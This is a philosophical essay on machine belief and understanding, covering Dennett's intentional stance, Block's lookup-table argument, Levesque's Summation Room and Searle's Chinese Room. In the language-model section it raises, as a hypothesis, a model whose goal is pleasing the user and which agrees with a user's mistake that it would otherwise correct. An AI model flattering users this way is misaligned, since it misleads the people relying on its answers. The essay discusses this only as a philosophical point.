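People can see patterns that aren't really there, as they do in tea leaves, and Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a test for which patterns are real. Dennett prints frames of 900 dots, arranged in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so each frame shows five black bars. He then adds different amounts of random noise to the frames.

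We can always describe a frame by giving the colour of each of its 900 dots, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). If only nine dots are wrong, it is shorter to state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of the 900 dots, so the exceptions take 90 bits and the rule perhaps a hundred more. As the noise increases, the list grows, and once the noise hides the bars completely, stating the rule no longer shortens the description. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

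He applies this to a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid invented by the mathematician John Conway in which each cell is on or off. A single rule governs the grid. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and any other cell goes off. The grid can hold a working computer, and therefore a chess program. One estimate for a machine of this kind is ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide. Applying the rule to every cell would predict the future perfectly, but would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. A person who realises that the cells are playing chess, and can read the position, may predict the next move in their head.

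Nothing in this world is hidden and its physics is complete, so the intentional stance can't be filling a gap in the physical explanation. On Dennett's view, the statement that the configuration is trying to save its rook is true if it picks out a real pattern in what the cells do.

The comparison with the dots is imperfect, because we can reprint the frame exactly from the rule and the exceptions, but nobody could recover ten trillion cells from the remark that White will probably save the rook. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work undermines Dennett's use of compression to justify high-level descriptions. Dennett allows that we often want only the pattern. That seems reasonable, but then what counts as a good description depends partly on what we want from it, so the test is less definite than it was for the dots.

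### Levels of description

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", came to similar conclusions from a practical perspective. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues that saying a machine believes something is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He thought that such attributions were perhaps never logically required, even for people.

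McCarthy argued that attributing beliefs to a program can be useful even if we have its complete code. We usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment. We could simulate it, but the simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and no finite number of simulations would give us a general statement about what the program does. Attributing beliefs also helps with repairs. If a booking program keeps offering seats on a full flight, an engineer can start from the idea that it falsely believes there are seats left, then look for where it stores that belief and the fault that produced it.

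Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence, proposed in *The Knowledge Level* (1982) that we can describe a computer at a level above the program. At this level, a machine has goals, possible actions and knowledge, and follows a single law that Newell called the principle of rationality. If the machine knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. When we say the machine knows something, we mean that we have to assume it has that knowledge for its behaviour to be rational. The level below describes how the machine stores the knowledge.

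Newell admitted that this level is incomplete. The principle doesn't determine which of two actions the machine will choose if both would achieve the goal, or how long the choice will take. Wikipedia's article *Intentional stance* quotes the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that we need the level of symbols to explain "why some tasks take longer or result in more errors than other tasks". McCarthy had noticed that a programmer can ignore the transistors completely, because the program determines what will happen, but that a description in terms of beliefs always leaves some behaviour open.

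The neuroscientist David Marr set out a different scheme with three levels in *Vision* (1982), using a cash register as an example. The top level describes what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, and addition suits prices because the total shouldn't depend on the order of the items, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The next level describes how the machine represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as adding the units first and carrying. The bottom level describes the wheels or circuits that carry out the procedure. Marr thought that people who studied only the bottom level would never understand vision, just as nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers.

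Marr's top level, which is easy to confuse with Newell's, describes which task a machine performs and why that task suits its purpose. Unlike Newell's, it attributes no knowledge to the machine. For example, we can explain a cash register at this level without concluding that it understands shopping. So we can agree that a complete account of a machine needs several levels and still deny that any of them has to mention belief or understanding.

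### Thermostats and lecterns

McCarthy accepted that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle thought this absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy which beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three: that it was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right.

McCarthy knew that we don't need to attribute beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He wanted to begin with easy cases, and compared leaving these out to starting the number system at two because nobody needs zero. He also approved of an electric blanket's instructions, which warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the whole room was hot and leave the bed too cold. That warning helps people put the control in the right place. But attributing beliefs and desires works a little on almost anything. Dennett mentions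 an electrician who told him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground and sometimes gets tricked into taking second best. Dennett even applies the approach to the lectern he is speaking from. If we assume that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put.

Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance gives us no new predictions. We already knew it would do nothing, and made up a belief and a desire to fit. He doesn't exclude the thermostat, but he says we credit it with too much if we say it believes the room is cold, because it has no concept of heat. If the same device were connected to a float and a valve, it would control the water level in a tank, so its state means only that something is too low.

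Dennett then imagines improving the device. We give it an eye that can spot people shivering, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. We let it choose the fuel, find the cheapest dealer and check the draught-proofing. Each addition makes it harder to find another job the device could do without internal changes, until it is reasonable to say that its states are about heat and about this room. Dennett draws no line where real belief begins, just as he draws none for comprehension, and he puts people at the far end of the same scale.

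Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter rule in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, which is to attribute wants and beliefs only when they explain a range of cases that no single mechanism covers. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single physiological explanation is likely to cover all of these cases and nothing else. In all of them, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. In a simple thermostat, one piece of metal bends as the room cools and closes the switch, and that covers every case in which we might say that the thermostat wanted the room warmer. By Bennett's rule, then, attributing wants helps explain the animal's behaviour but adds nothing to the explanation of the thermostat's. I think this is a better answer than Dennett's to the complaint that the stance applies to too much, because it limits where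 the stance applies. The chess program meets the rule, at least for a modest range of behaviour, since no one step in its calculations corresponds to protecting a rook.

### Useful or true?

A claim can be useful without being true. Engineers build bridges with Newton's mechanics, although Einstein's is more accurate. Peter Smith, a critic of Dennett, says it is strictly false that the Earth and the Moon attract each other as two points, however useful the assumption is. Perhaps "the program wants to save its rook" is a convenient falsehood of the same kind.

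Dennett replies that success like this needs an explanation. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart shows where the rocks are. Astrologers also see patterns in people's lives, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns. Although we choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, whether it works is an objective fact.

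That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the pattern is imaginary. It doesn't satisfy Fodor, who agreed that we predict each other very well by talking about beliefs but held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures. Dennett thinks such structures may exist, but that the pattern in our behaviour would be real without them. He accepts the surprising consequence that two people might describe Ella's beliefs differently and predict her behaviour equally well over the years, yet disagree about whether she will kill herself. Even if she does, he says, this need not show that the person who expected it had been right about her beliefs all along. Each description gets some cases wrong, and there may be no further fact about which is correct.

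Many people will find that hard to believe about Ella, who presumably knows something about her own state of mind, but easier to believe about a chess program. This suggests that when we say a person believes something, we usually mean more than that the description predicts well. Defenders of attribution disagree about what else we mean.

### Language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

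Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against five conditions from different theories. The state should carry information, as a thermometer reading does about the temperature. It should affect what the system does. It should take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Its structure should mirror the structure of what it represents, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. A process of selection should explain why the system has it, as evolution explains why toads have a state that responds to small, dark, moving things. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five, largely on evidence from probes and from experiments that alter a model's activations. They count training as a selection process like evolution because it keeps the weights that reduce error. They grant that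 a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of these conditions to some extent, but think that language models meet them much better.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. A model that works as a programming agent breaks a job into steps, edits files, runs tests and changes its plan when a test fails. We naturally say that the model believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. But its goals come from the user's instructions, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. I don't find the source of the goals very worrying, since employees also get many of their goals from somebody else. Goldstein and Levinstein take instability more seriously. If a small change in the wording of a question leads to very different behaviour, it is hard to say that the model has one set of beliefs and pursues one set of goals.

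Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess with you has no interest in the poem another wrote yesterday. Or perhaps the model has a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply could become too easy, because almost any answer might please somebody, and a goal that fits every possible output explains no more than saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is. The goal would explain something if it let us predict, for example, that the model will agree with a user's mistake that it would otherwise correct. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

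Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a bolder claim in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), where they argue that advanced language models have beliefs, desires, intentions, knowledge and understanding. They leave aside whether models are conscious. They start from observable behavior, such as answering questions and making suggestions, whereas Goldstein and Levinstein start from theories of the mind. Cappelen and Dever reason that something that answers questions must know things, and that whatever knows something also believes it.

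The difficulty is in the first step. In a loose sense of "answer", a railway timetable answers questions without knowing anything. In a stricter sense, only something that knows can answer, but then a sceptic won't agree that we have observed a language model answering. Cappelen and Dever maintain that people mean it literally when they say that ChatGPT answered them, but a claim meant literally can still be false.

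Grzankowski and colleagues treat this habit of speech as evidence, though other evidence can overturn it. People who talked to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, sometimes mistakenly credited it with a mind. But ordinary usage also helps fix what our words mean. For example, it gives biologists a rough idea of what to count as a plant, even if they later find that kelp isn't one. Under the position Grzankowski and colleagues call modest inflationism, we can attribute a mental state to a language model if the model satisfies a plausible, undemanding account of that state.

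Belief is their main example. On an account like Fodor's, a belief is an internal state that has content, can be true or false, and plays the usual part in producing behaviour. Human belief may also involve self-awareness or emotion, so they call the simpler kind "F-belief", which they still regard as mental. They think desire and knowledge can have similarly simple forms. They are much more cautious about consciousness, moral agency and imaginative creativity. Many theorists connect consciousness with emotional sensitivity and a highly integrated mind.

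### From belief to understanding

Understanding isn't on either of these lists, I think because the word has several senses. If we mean the ability to use and apply something, the case for attributing belief mostly supports attributing understanding too. We can predict a system well from the intentional stance only if it acts sensibly in many situations, which is roughly what that ability is. But the case for belief doesn't support attributing the feeling that something has fallen into place, which is another sense of understanding.

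Grasping a meaning is an intermediate case. A system can't literally believe that a room is cold unless its state is about cold, so showing that a machine has that belief also shows that it grasps meaning at least a little. Dennett uses the improved thermostat to try to show how a machine could come to have this kind of understanding.

Having beliefs about things doesn't guarantee a grasp of how they connect. Grimm's driver rightly believed that the ignition switch was to blame, but didn't understand how. A language model might likewise hold many true beliefs about physics without grasping how they connect. But when we take the intentional stance, we assume that a rational system will draw the conclusions it needs from its beliefs, so a machine that we can predict well this way on unfamiliar problems probably grasps some connections. How the machine gets its answers also matters. Goldstein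 and Levinstein mention a proposal by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, who use the term "principled understanding" only when a model connects facts by a compact internal procedure instead of memorising them.

Chess provides a real example, because programmers have worked out the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces and stored them all in enormous tables. A program that consults such a table plays these endings perfectly, and you can predict its moves by assuming it wants to win and knows how. Dennett's test is about behaviour, and the program behaves at least as rationally as any grandmaster. Yet many people who hear how it chooses its moves will no longer want to say it understands the ending.

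## The case that the kind of mechanism decides

The chess program that looks up its endgame moves suggests a position between the two described so far. On this view, a machine's mechanism both explains its behaviour and determines whether it understands. Two programs could make exactly the same moves, one with understanding and one without, because they arrive at the moves differently. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument for this view in 1981. He wrote about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. Of the four senses of "understand", the closest to this is grasping how things connect, which is the sense meant here unless another is named.

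### A better behavioural definition

Block wanted to refute the idea that intelligence is just a matter of behaving in certain ways. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he first makes the idea as strong as he can.

If we define intelligence as passing Turing's test, we can't say that an unintelligent machine passed by luck or that an intelligent one failed for some unrelated reason. So Block replaces passing the test with being disposed to pass it. He also removes the human judge, because judges might reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style and are easy to fool. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, picked out key words. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block thinks it would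 be silly to make a machine's intelligence depend on how gullible people are. Instead, he assumes for the sake of argument that we can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning minds.

Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but are never disposed to show it. Similarly, an intelligent being might choose to act stupid, or be paralysed. Block therefore revises the definition again, so that conversational intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be", including remarks the questioner could have made but didn't. A being can have this capacity without ever using it. The definition is hard to attack in the usual ways, because although people can pretend to be in pain, it is difficult to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

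### Aunt Bertha's conversations

Block then describes a machine that meets the definition. English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so many in an hour, so two people could type only finitely many conversations in that time. He imagines a huge team of programmers going through all of these conversations and keeping those in which one speaker's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

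The machine that uses this collection is very simple. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the questioner answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. A version that needs less storage keeps a branching tree, with one reply for each thing the questioner might say at each point. Both versions are lookup tables, which store a ready-made answer for each possible input, in this case everything said so far.

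A version of this idea appeared in 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses would satisfy Turing's definition without thinking in the usual sense. Shieber (2007) quotes the passage in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. McCarthy later allowed that thermostats could have beliefs.

The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, so by the improved definition it is intelligent. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, no capacity for behaviour is enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He calls this conclusion psychologism.

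The argument depends on whether we accept the verdict about the toaster. Someone might object that Block gives "intelligent" a new meaning, since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. He replies with a story about a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Using a trick from a comic book, the man copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so that they are really playing each other. Once we know this, we stop calling him a genius, which shows that our ordinary idea of intelligence already allows that good performance can mislead us.

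Block denies that, by this standard, every computer merely passes on its programmers' intelligence. If his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. A machine built with general methods for learning and solving problems would produce puns that nobody had thought of, and its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents produced us. Language models belong with this second kind of machine, at least when they say something new.

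Block objects to the machine because its processing is so elementary, although the story of the chess trick suggests that its fault is borrowing other people's thoughts. He says in a footnote that the machine would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident had produced it, with no programmers at all. This separates him from Grimm, who thinks the way somebody came by a true belief can decide whether they understand. For Block, only the present mechanism matters, and he thinks it needs a certain "richness", perhaps the use of abstract principles in solving problems and learning. He admits that he can't say much more about what richness is. He can still refute the definition, just as we can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one. But anyone who wants to know whether a particular machine understands needs a fuller account of richness.

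### Martians

Psychologism may seem prejudiced in favour of human beings. Block imagines that we meet Martians who behave just as we do. We trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals. Then psychologists from both planets discover that Martian minds work quite differently. Perhaps we draw conclusions directly from sentences in our own language, while they first translate everything into a logical notation that makes this easier. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to decide from this that the Martians had never been intelligent.

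Psychologism is only the view that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behaviour, which leaves room for many kinds that can. We can therefore rule out a lookup table without saying that a mind must work like ours.

A tougher version of the worry is the question of what Block would say if people turned out to work like his machine. He finds this about as threatening as asking an atheist what would follow if he himself were God. God would then exist, but that gives the atheist no reason to change his mind. Block isn't sure what he would say about human intelligence if people did work this way, but he thinks psychology gives overwhelming evidence that they don't. Common sense supports him, since nobody could have recorded in advance your reply to a sentence you have just read for the first time.

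### How big the table would be

A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 20,000 to the power of 100, or about 10^430, different strings of 100 words, each taking about half a minute to say. Most of these strings are gibberish, but the number of sensible conversations is still enormous. Block counts only twenty-word sentences that make sense, and supposes there are 10^15 of them. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

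Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. The behavioural definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so a single imaginable case of the behaviour without the intelligence refutes it, even if the laws of physics rule that case out. He adds, less seriously, that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, where creatures the size of electrons could do the recording for us.

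The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts the logical point but denies that it makes Turing's test poor evidence about real machines. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculates how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. He assumes that speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations, and the size of the store, by about 100,000. He also assumes, very generously, that one bit fits into the smallest volume that has any meaning in physics. A store the size of the universe could then cover about 37 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times older, and so ten times wider, would add a little over half a second. Answers from distant parts of the store would arrive long after the conversation was over, and allowing for the speed of light lowers the limit to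 about 27 seconds. A more realistic store, a mile in radius and holding a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

We might therefore add to the definition that the machine must not need a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Dennett urged a condition like this on Block when he heard an early version of the argument, and Shieber calls his own version the "compact conception" of intelligence. Block answers that anyone who adds it has conceded his point, because how much a machine stores is a fact about its insides. That seems correct, but Shieber can reply that we can infer this fact from behaviour. The universe could not hold the table Block's machine would need to talk sensibly for an hour on whatever we choose, so a machine that does this must work some other way. Psychologism can therefore be true as a claim about what intelligence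 is, while Block's machine gives us no practical reason to doubt that a long conversation is evidence of intelligence.

### Is the table really stupid?

Other critics dispute the argument on grounds that do not depend on physics. In *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. On his account, the example even supports a form of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be "chaos inside".

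The machine has no information about events after the programmers finished, and no replies once the hour is up. Block had considered both limits. He says that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, and that people also stop talking eventually, because they die. The comparison with death isn't quite fair, because a person who dies after an hour could have gone on if she had lived, and nothing in the table corresponds to what she would have said. Block accepts this difference, but thinks we can describe it only by talking about the mechanisms that would have kept her going, which is psychologism again. Both sides agree that the table lacks something that would matter in a longer conversation, but they disagree about whether to call it behaviour or mechanism.

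The computer scientist Drew McDermott goes further and doubts that the table is stupid. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he asks us to suppose that somebody has written an accurate model of Aunt Bertha's mind. The program reads a remark, works out a reaction from its stored knowledge, which includes her husband's name, Herb, then updates that knowledge and waits for the next remark. Most of us would at least consider calling this program intelligent.

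Programmers often use software that makes a program faster by doing some of its calculations in advance. McDermott imagines doing this with no limit on time or space. For every remark the judge might open with, we work out the program's reaction in advance and replace the calculation with an instruction of the form "if the judge types this, print that". We then do the same for every possible second remark, and so on for an hour of conversation. The fact about Herb eventually disappears from the program's store of knowledge, because the word "Herb" is already written into each of the countless replies where it is the answer. The result is Block's table. The program's replies did not change at any step, and McDermott can find no plausible step at which it stopped being intelligent.

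He also thinks the table seems so stupid to us because we picture a person leafing through it, who would understand nothing. But no such person exists, and the fair comparison is between Aunt Bertha and the table as a whole.

The absence of a sharp line doesn't settle the matter, since a man can go bald one hair at a time. McDermott's own rules also raise a more particular difficulty. He rules out a table that actors have filled in. If an actor types Aunt Bertha's replies down a wire, he says, we are talking to the actor. If a crowd of actors records replies to everything we might say next, we are still talking to actors, with a short delay, and a longer delay makes no difference. But McDermott's method of filling in the table requires working out how the model of Aunt Bertha would react in every possible conversation. He says that rewriting the model as a table is mindless, but this calculation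 is part of the rewriting. If the actors' table only relays the actors' intelligence, it is hard to see why McDermott's table doesn't relay the model's.

His argument still weakens Block's. It is natural to call the machine trivial if we look only at the search procedure, but much less so if we also count the table, which might contain the results of more thinking than the human race has ever done.

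### The Summation Room

These questions are easier to judge when we know exactly what the table would have to contain. Hector Levesque's *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) uses such a case, arithmetic, to answer Searle's claim that the man in his Chinese Room could memorise the whole rule book and still understand no Chinese. Levesque replies that this depends on the book. If it were a thorough course in Chinese for English speakers, anyone who memorised it would learn Chinese. Searle needs a book that produces perfect replies without teaching the language, and Levesque thinks there is no such book. Nobody knows what a real rule book for Chinese would look like, so he argues from the simpler case.

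A person who can't add sits in a room. People outside hand in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and ask for the total. The room contains Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, the section given by the second, and so on, and copies out the total printed at the end. Everybody can agree that this is not adding, any more than phoning a friend for the answer would be.

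But Book A needs 10^200 entries. Even if the universe had 10^100 atoms, as Levesque generously allows, each atom would have to hold 10^100 numbers. A partial table would not help either, because in 2009 one could hope to store at most about 10^20 entries, and a random list would have a 1 in 10^180 chance of being among them.

Book B is a pamphlet with four procedures. They work in the same way on a shorter list, such as 47, 85 and 96.

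1. The first procedure uses a ten-by-ten table to turn any two digits into a two-digit answer. For 9 and 3, the table gives 12.
2. The second combines a digit with a three-digit number by using the table three times. To combine 9 with 013, the person looks up 9 and 3, gets 12, and keeps the 2 as the last digit. The 1 left over goes with the middle digit, which is also 1. The table gives 02, so the middle digit becomes 2. The 0 left over goes with the first digit, 0, and gives 00. The answer is 022.
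3. The third takes a whole column of digits and applies the second procedure to each in turn. For the right-hand column, 7, 5 and 6, it starts from 000 and goes to 007, 012 and 018.
4. The fourth takes the columns from right to left. The person writes down the 8 from 018 and starts the next column from 001, which is the remaining 01 with a zero in front. With 4, 8 and 9, this goes to 005, 013 and 022. As this is the last column, the person writes all of 022 in front of the 8.

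The paper now reads 0228, and 228 is the sum of 47, 85 and 96. The book never mentions addition, but Levesque says that the person is adding, and that anyone who memorises the book learns how to add. The book's procedures are much the same as those most of us learned at school.

### Between the two books

Book B also uses a table, which might suggest that it differs from Book A only in degree, so Levesque considers cases between them. Book D is like Book B but takes the digits two at a time, using a 100-by-100 table, so in effect it adds in base 100. Book C uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10^20 entries. The person uses it to add the first two numbers, then to add the third to the result, and so on, keeping track of carries. Levesque counts this as adding too, in base ten billion. In binary, a two-by-two table is enough.

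The size of the table therefore doesn't determine whether a person is adding or looking up the answer, since the same table can be used for either. The person with Book C, who uses the device over and over, is adding. But if the job were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a person who used the same device once and copied out the answer would not be adding.

Levesque judges a procedure by whether it extends to longer lists. Taken literally, Book B covers only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. He says we do its user "a courtesy" when we say that she can add, because we can see that another page would let her handle a list of any length. An extra page would not do the same for Book A, because longer lists would need a new and far larger table.

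He concludes that when there are too many possible questions to store the answers, the only way left is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. In his view, any procedure that does this for every list is addition, however odd it looks. He compares this to a method of multiplying that Anatoly Karatsuba and Yuri Ofman published in 1962. Few people would have thought of it, but nobody would deny that it is multiplication. At school we work out 23 × 45 with four small multiplications, but their method needs only three: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 5 = 15, and (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) = 45. Taking 8 and 15 from 45 leaves 22, and 800 + 220 + 15 = 1,035.

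Levesque sees no reason to think that anyone could fake an unlimited conversation in Chinese if we can't fake even the twelve-character replies in the Summation Room. If Levesque is right, Searle is wrong to say that he could memorise the book and still not know the language.

### Adding without understanding addition

This conclusion is premature, because adding is different from understanding addition. Levesque himself says that the user of Book B need not realise she is adding. We could print the book in unfamiliar symbols, and she might never suspect that they had anything to do with numbers. He compares her to a man who speaks French but doesn't know that it is Alice's first language. The man knows how to speak Alice's first language without knowing that he does.

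Suppose we give the user of the disguised book three bags of apples and ask how many apples there are altogether. She has memorised everything she needs to work it out, but she can't answer because she doesn't know that the symbols count things. So she has very little understanding of addition, even if understanding means only the ability to use and apply something. She does no better if it means grasping how things connect. If we ask whether the answer would change if the list came in a different order, she can run the procedures again and report that the answer was the same, and after several attempts she may guess that it always will be. A child who has pushed two heaps of counters together can see why the order doesn't matter. The user of Book B is in the same position as Dennett's clerk, who compared two long numbers by crossing out marks.

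Levesque says at the start that he won't need to distinguish between knowing how to speak a language, understanding what is being said and being intelligent, but he does need to for his reply to Searle. He has shown only that the person with Book B knows how to add. The corresponding claim about Searle is that he would know how to produce Chinese conversation. Searle could accept that, since his complaint was that he wouldn't know what any of it meant.

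Conversation demands more than arithmetic, which helps Levesque's case. People can only hand the Summation Room lists of numbers, but a Chinese speaker can ask the Chinese Room about apples, or what would happen if the order changed, or why. No book could be large enough to store the answers to all such questions, so a book that dealt with them properly would have to contain procedures for working out how one thing bears on another. This is a good reason to think that the book and its user together would have something like a grasp of connections, but a much weaker reason to think that the user would know what the symbols stand for.

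### Compact procedures

A program that succeeds on far more cases than it could store must be relying on regularities in the task. This applies to language models. The largest have trillions of weights at most, far fewer than 10^430 strings of words, so they aren't answering unfamiliar questions by looking them up in Block's table.

We can be confident that a program's success is general without asking every possible question. Shieber compares asking questions to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three out of four darts land on red, the board might still be mostly another color, but if 750 out of 1,000 do, the chance that less than half of it is red is below 1 in 10^27. The questions have to be a fair sample, though, and a judge who asks only about the usual subjects samples only a small part of what could be asked.

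A compact program may rely on the wrong regularity. A rule that makes every verb agree with the nearest noun is shorter than the correct rule of English and works in most short sentences. ELIZA was very compact and replied to everything, though mostly poorly. Many shortcuts that work most of the time lie between an enormous lookup table and the correct procedure, and a program's small size does not rule them out. We can rule them out only by testing the cases in which they fail or by looking inside the program.

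A compact procedure can also be entirely correct without giving its user understanding. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, whom McDermott quotes, say that somebody who can find square roots only in a printed table doesn't fully understand what a square root is. Somebody else might find the square root of 10 by a rule, guessing 3, dividing 10 by 3 to get 3.33, and averaging the two to get about 3.17. Repeating the last two steps gives as many correct decimals as anyone wants. The rule is short and works for every positive number, yet a person can follow it with no idea why it works. Someone who understands it sees a rectangle with an area of 10 and sides of 3 and 3.33, and sees that averaging the sides brings it closer to a square. She can also say how to change the rule to find a cube root.

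Block's more extreme case was a computer that predicts everything you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so the amount it stores needn't grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block still thought it was arguably not intelligent, because it was calculating the paths of particles and not doing philosophy. This is hard to reconcile with his willingness to count the Martians as intelligent, since a machine that tracks everything in your brain hardly lacks richness. In 2002 he told Shieber that the passage goes too far.

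Memorising many facts doesn't rule out understanding either. Most people who are good at arithmetic remember the small sums and work out the rest. A language model may well do something similar, recalling a famous proof word for word and working through an unfamiliar one. If the kind of mechanism decides whether a model understands, we may have to say that the same model understands one question and only remembers the answer to another. Researchers have found compact procedures inside trained networks for particular tasks, so this position can also be applied task by task.

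## The objection that symbol manipulation has no meaning

A person can follow a correct procedure without knowing what its symbols stand for, as the user of Levesque's disguised adding book does. Searle argued that a computer with only a program is always in this position, however good the program is. His objection is about understanding in the sense of grasping meaning.

### The Chinese Room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can't tell written Chinese from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and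 the symbols he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this.

Suppose the story is about a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. The next batch contains a question about whether the man ate the hamburger, and Searle follows the rules and hands back the Chinese for "no". In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers equally well. He answers the English questions because he knows what they mean, but he answers the Chinese ones by matching shapes, with no idea that the story is about food.

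A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks, so if he doesn't understand the story, neither does the computer. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says that he understands French less well than English and German less well still, but he thinks the computer has no understanding at all. He concludes that running the program isn't enough for understanding, since it can run without any, and he sees no reason to think that people understand stories by running anything like it.

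### Syntax and semantics

Searle later argued from general premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives his version of 1984, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. So programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

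Syntax here means handling symbols according to their form, and semantics means what the symbols stand for. A logic student can learn to write "Q" whenever "P" and "if P then Q" appear on the page without being told what P and Q stand for.

Searle denies only that running the right program could be enough for a machine to think. He accepts that machines can think, since he says we are machines and we think. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might think too, and that people might one day build a thinking machine with the same causal powers as a brain.

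Critics of the first premise point out that a running program is a physical process. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. Searle replies that the same program could run on electronics, water pipes, or stones and a roll of toilet paper, so no special property of any one material can come from the program. This reply works well against someone who thinks electricity matters, but poorly against Dennett, who thinks what matters is the organisation all these versions share, which is the way each state leads to the next.

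The philosopher Georges Rey makes a different criticism. We can describe a program without mentioning what its symbols mean, but it doesn't follow that they mean nothing. A librarian can shelve books by the numbers on their spines without knowing the system, and the numbers still stand for subjects.

The third premise relies on the Chinese Room, so the derivation is only as strong as that thought experiment. It makes little difference that language models calculate with lists of numbers instead of matching symbols to a script. In principle, the man in the room could do the multiplication and addition by hand and still have no idea what the conversation was about.

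### Who would understand?

The most common reply, called the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do every step in his head and work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't know which word meant hamburger. Levesque's answer, as we saw, shows at most that Searle would know how to produce Chinese.

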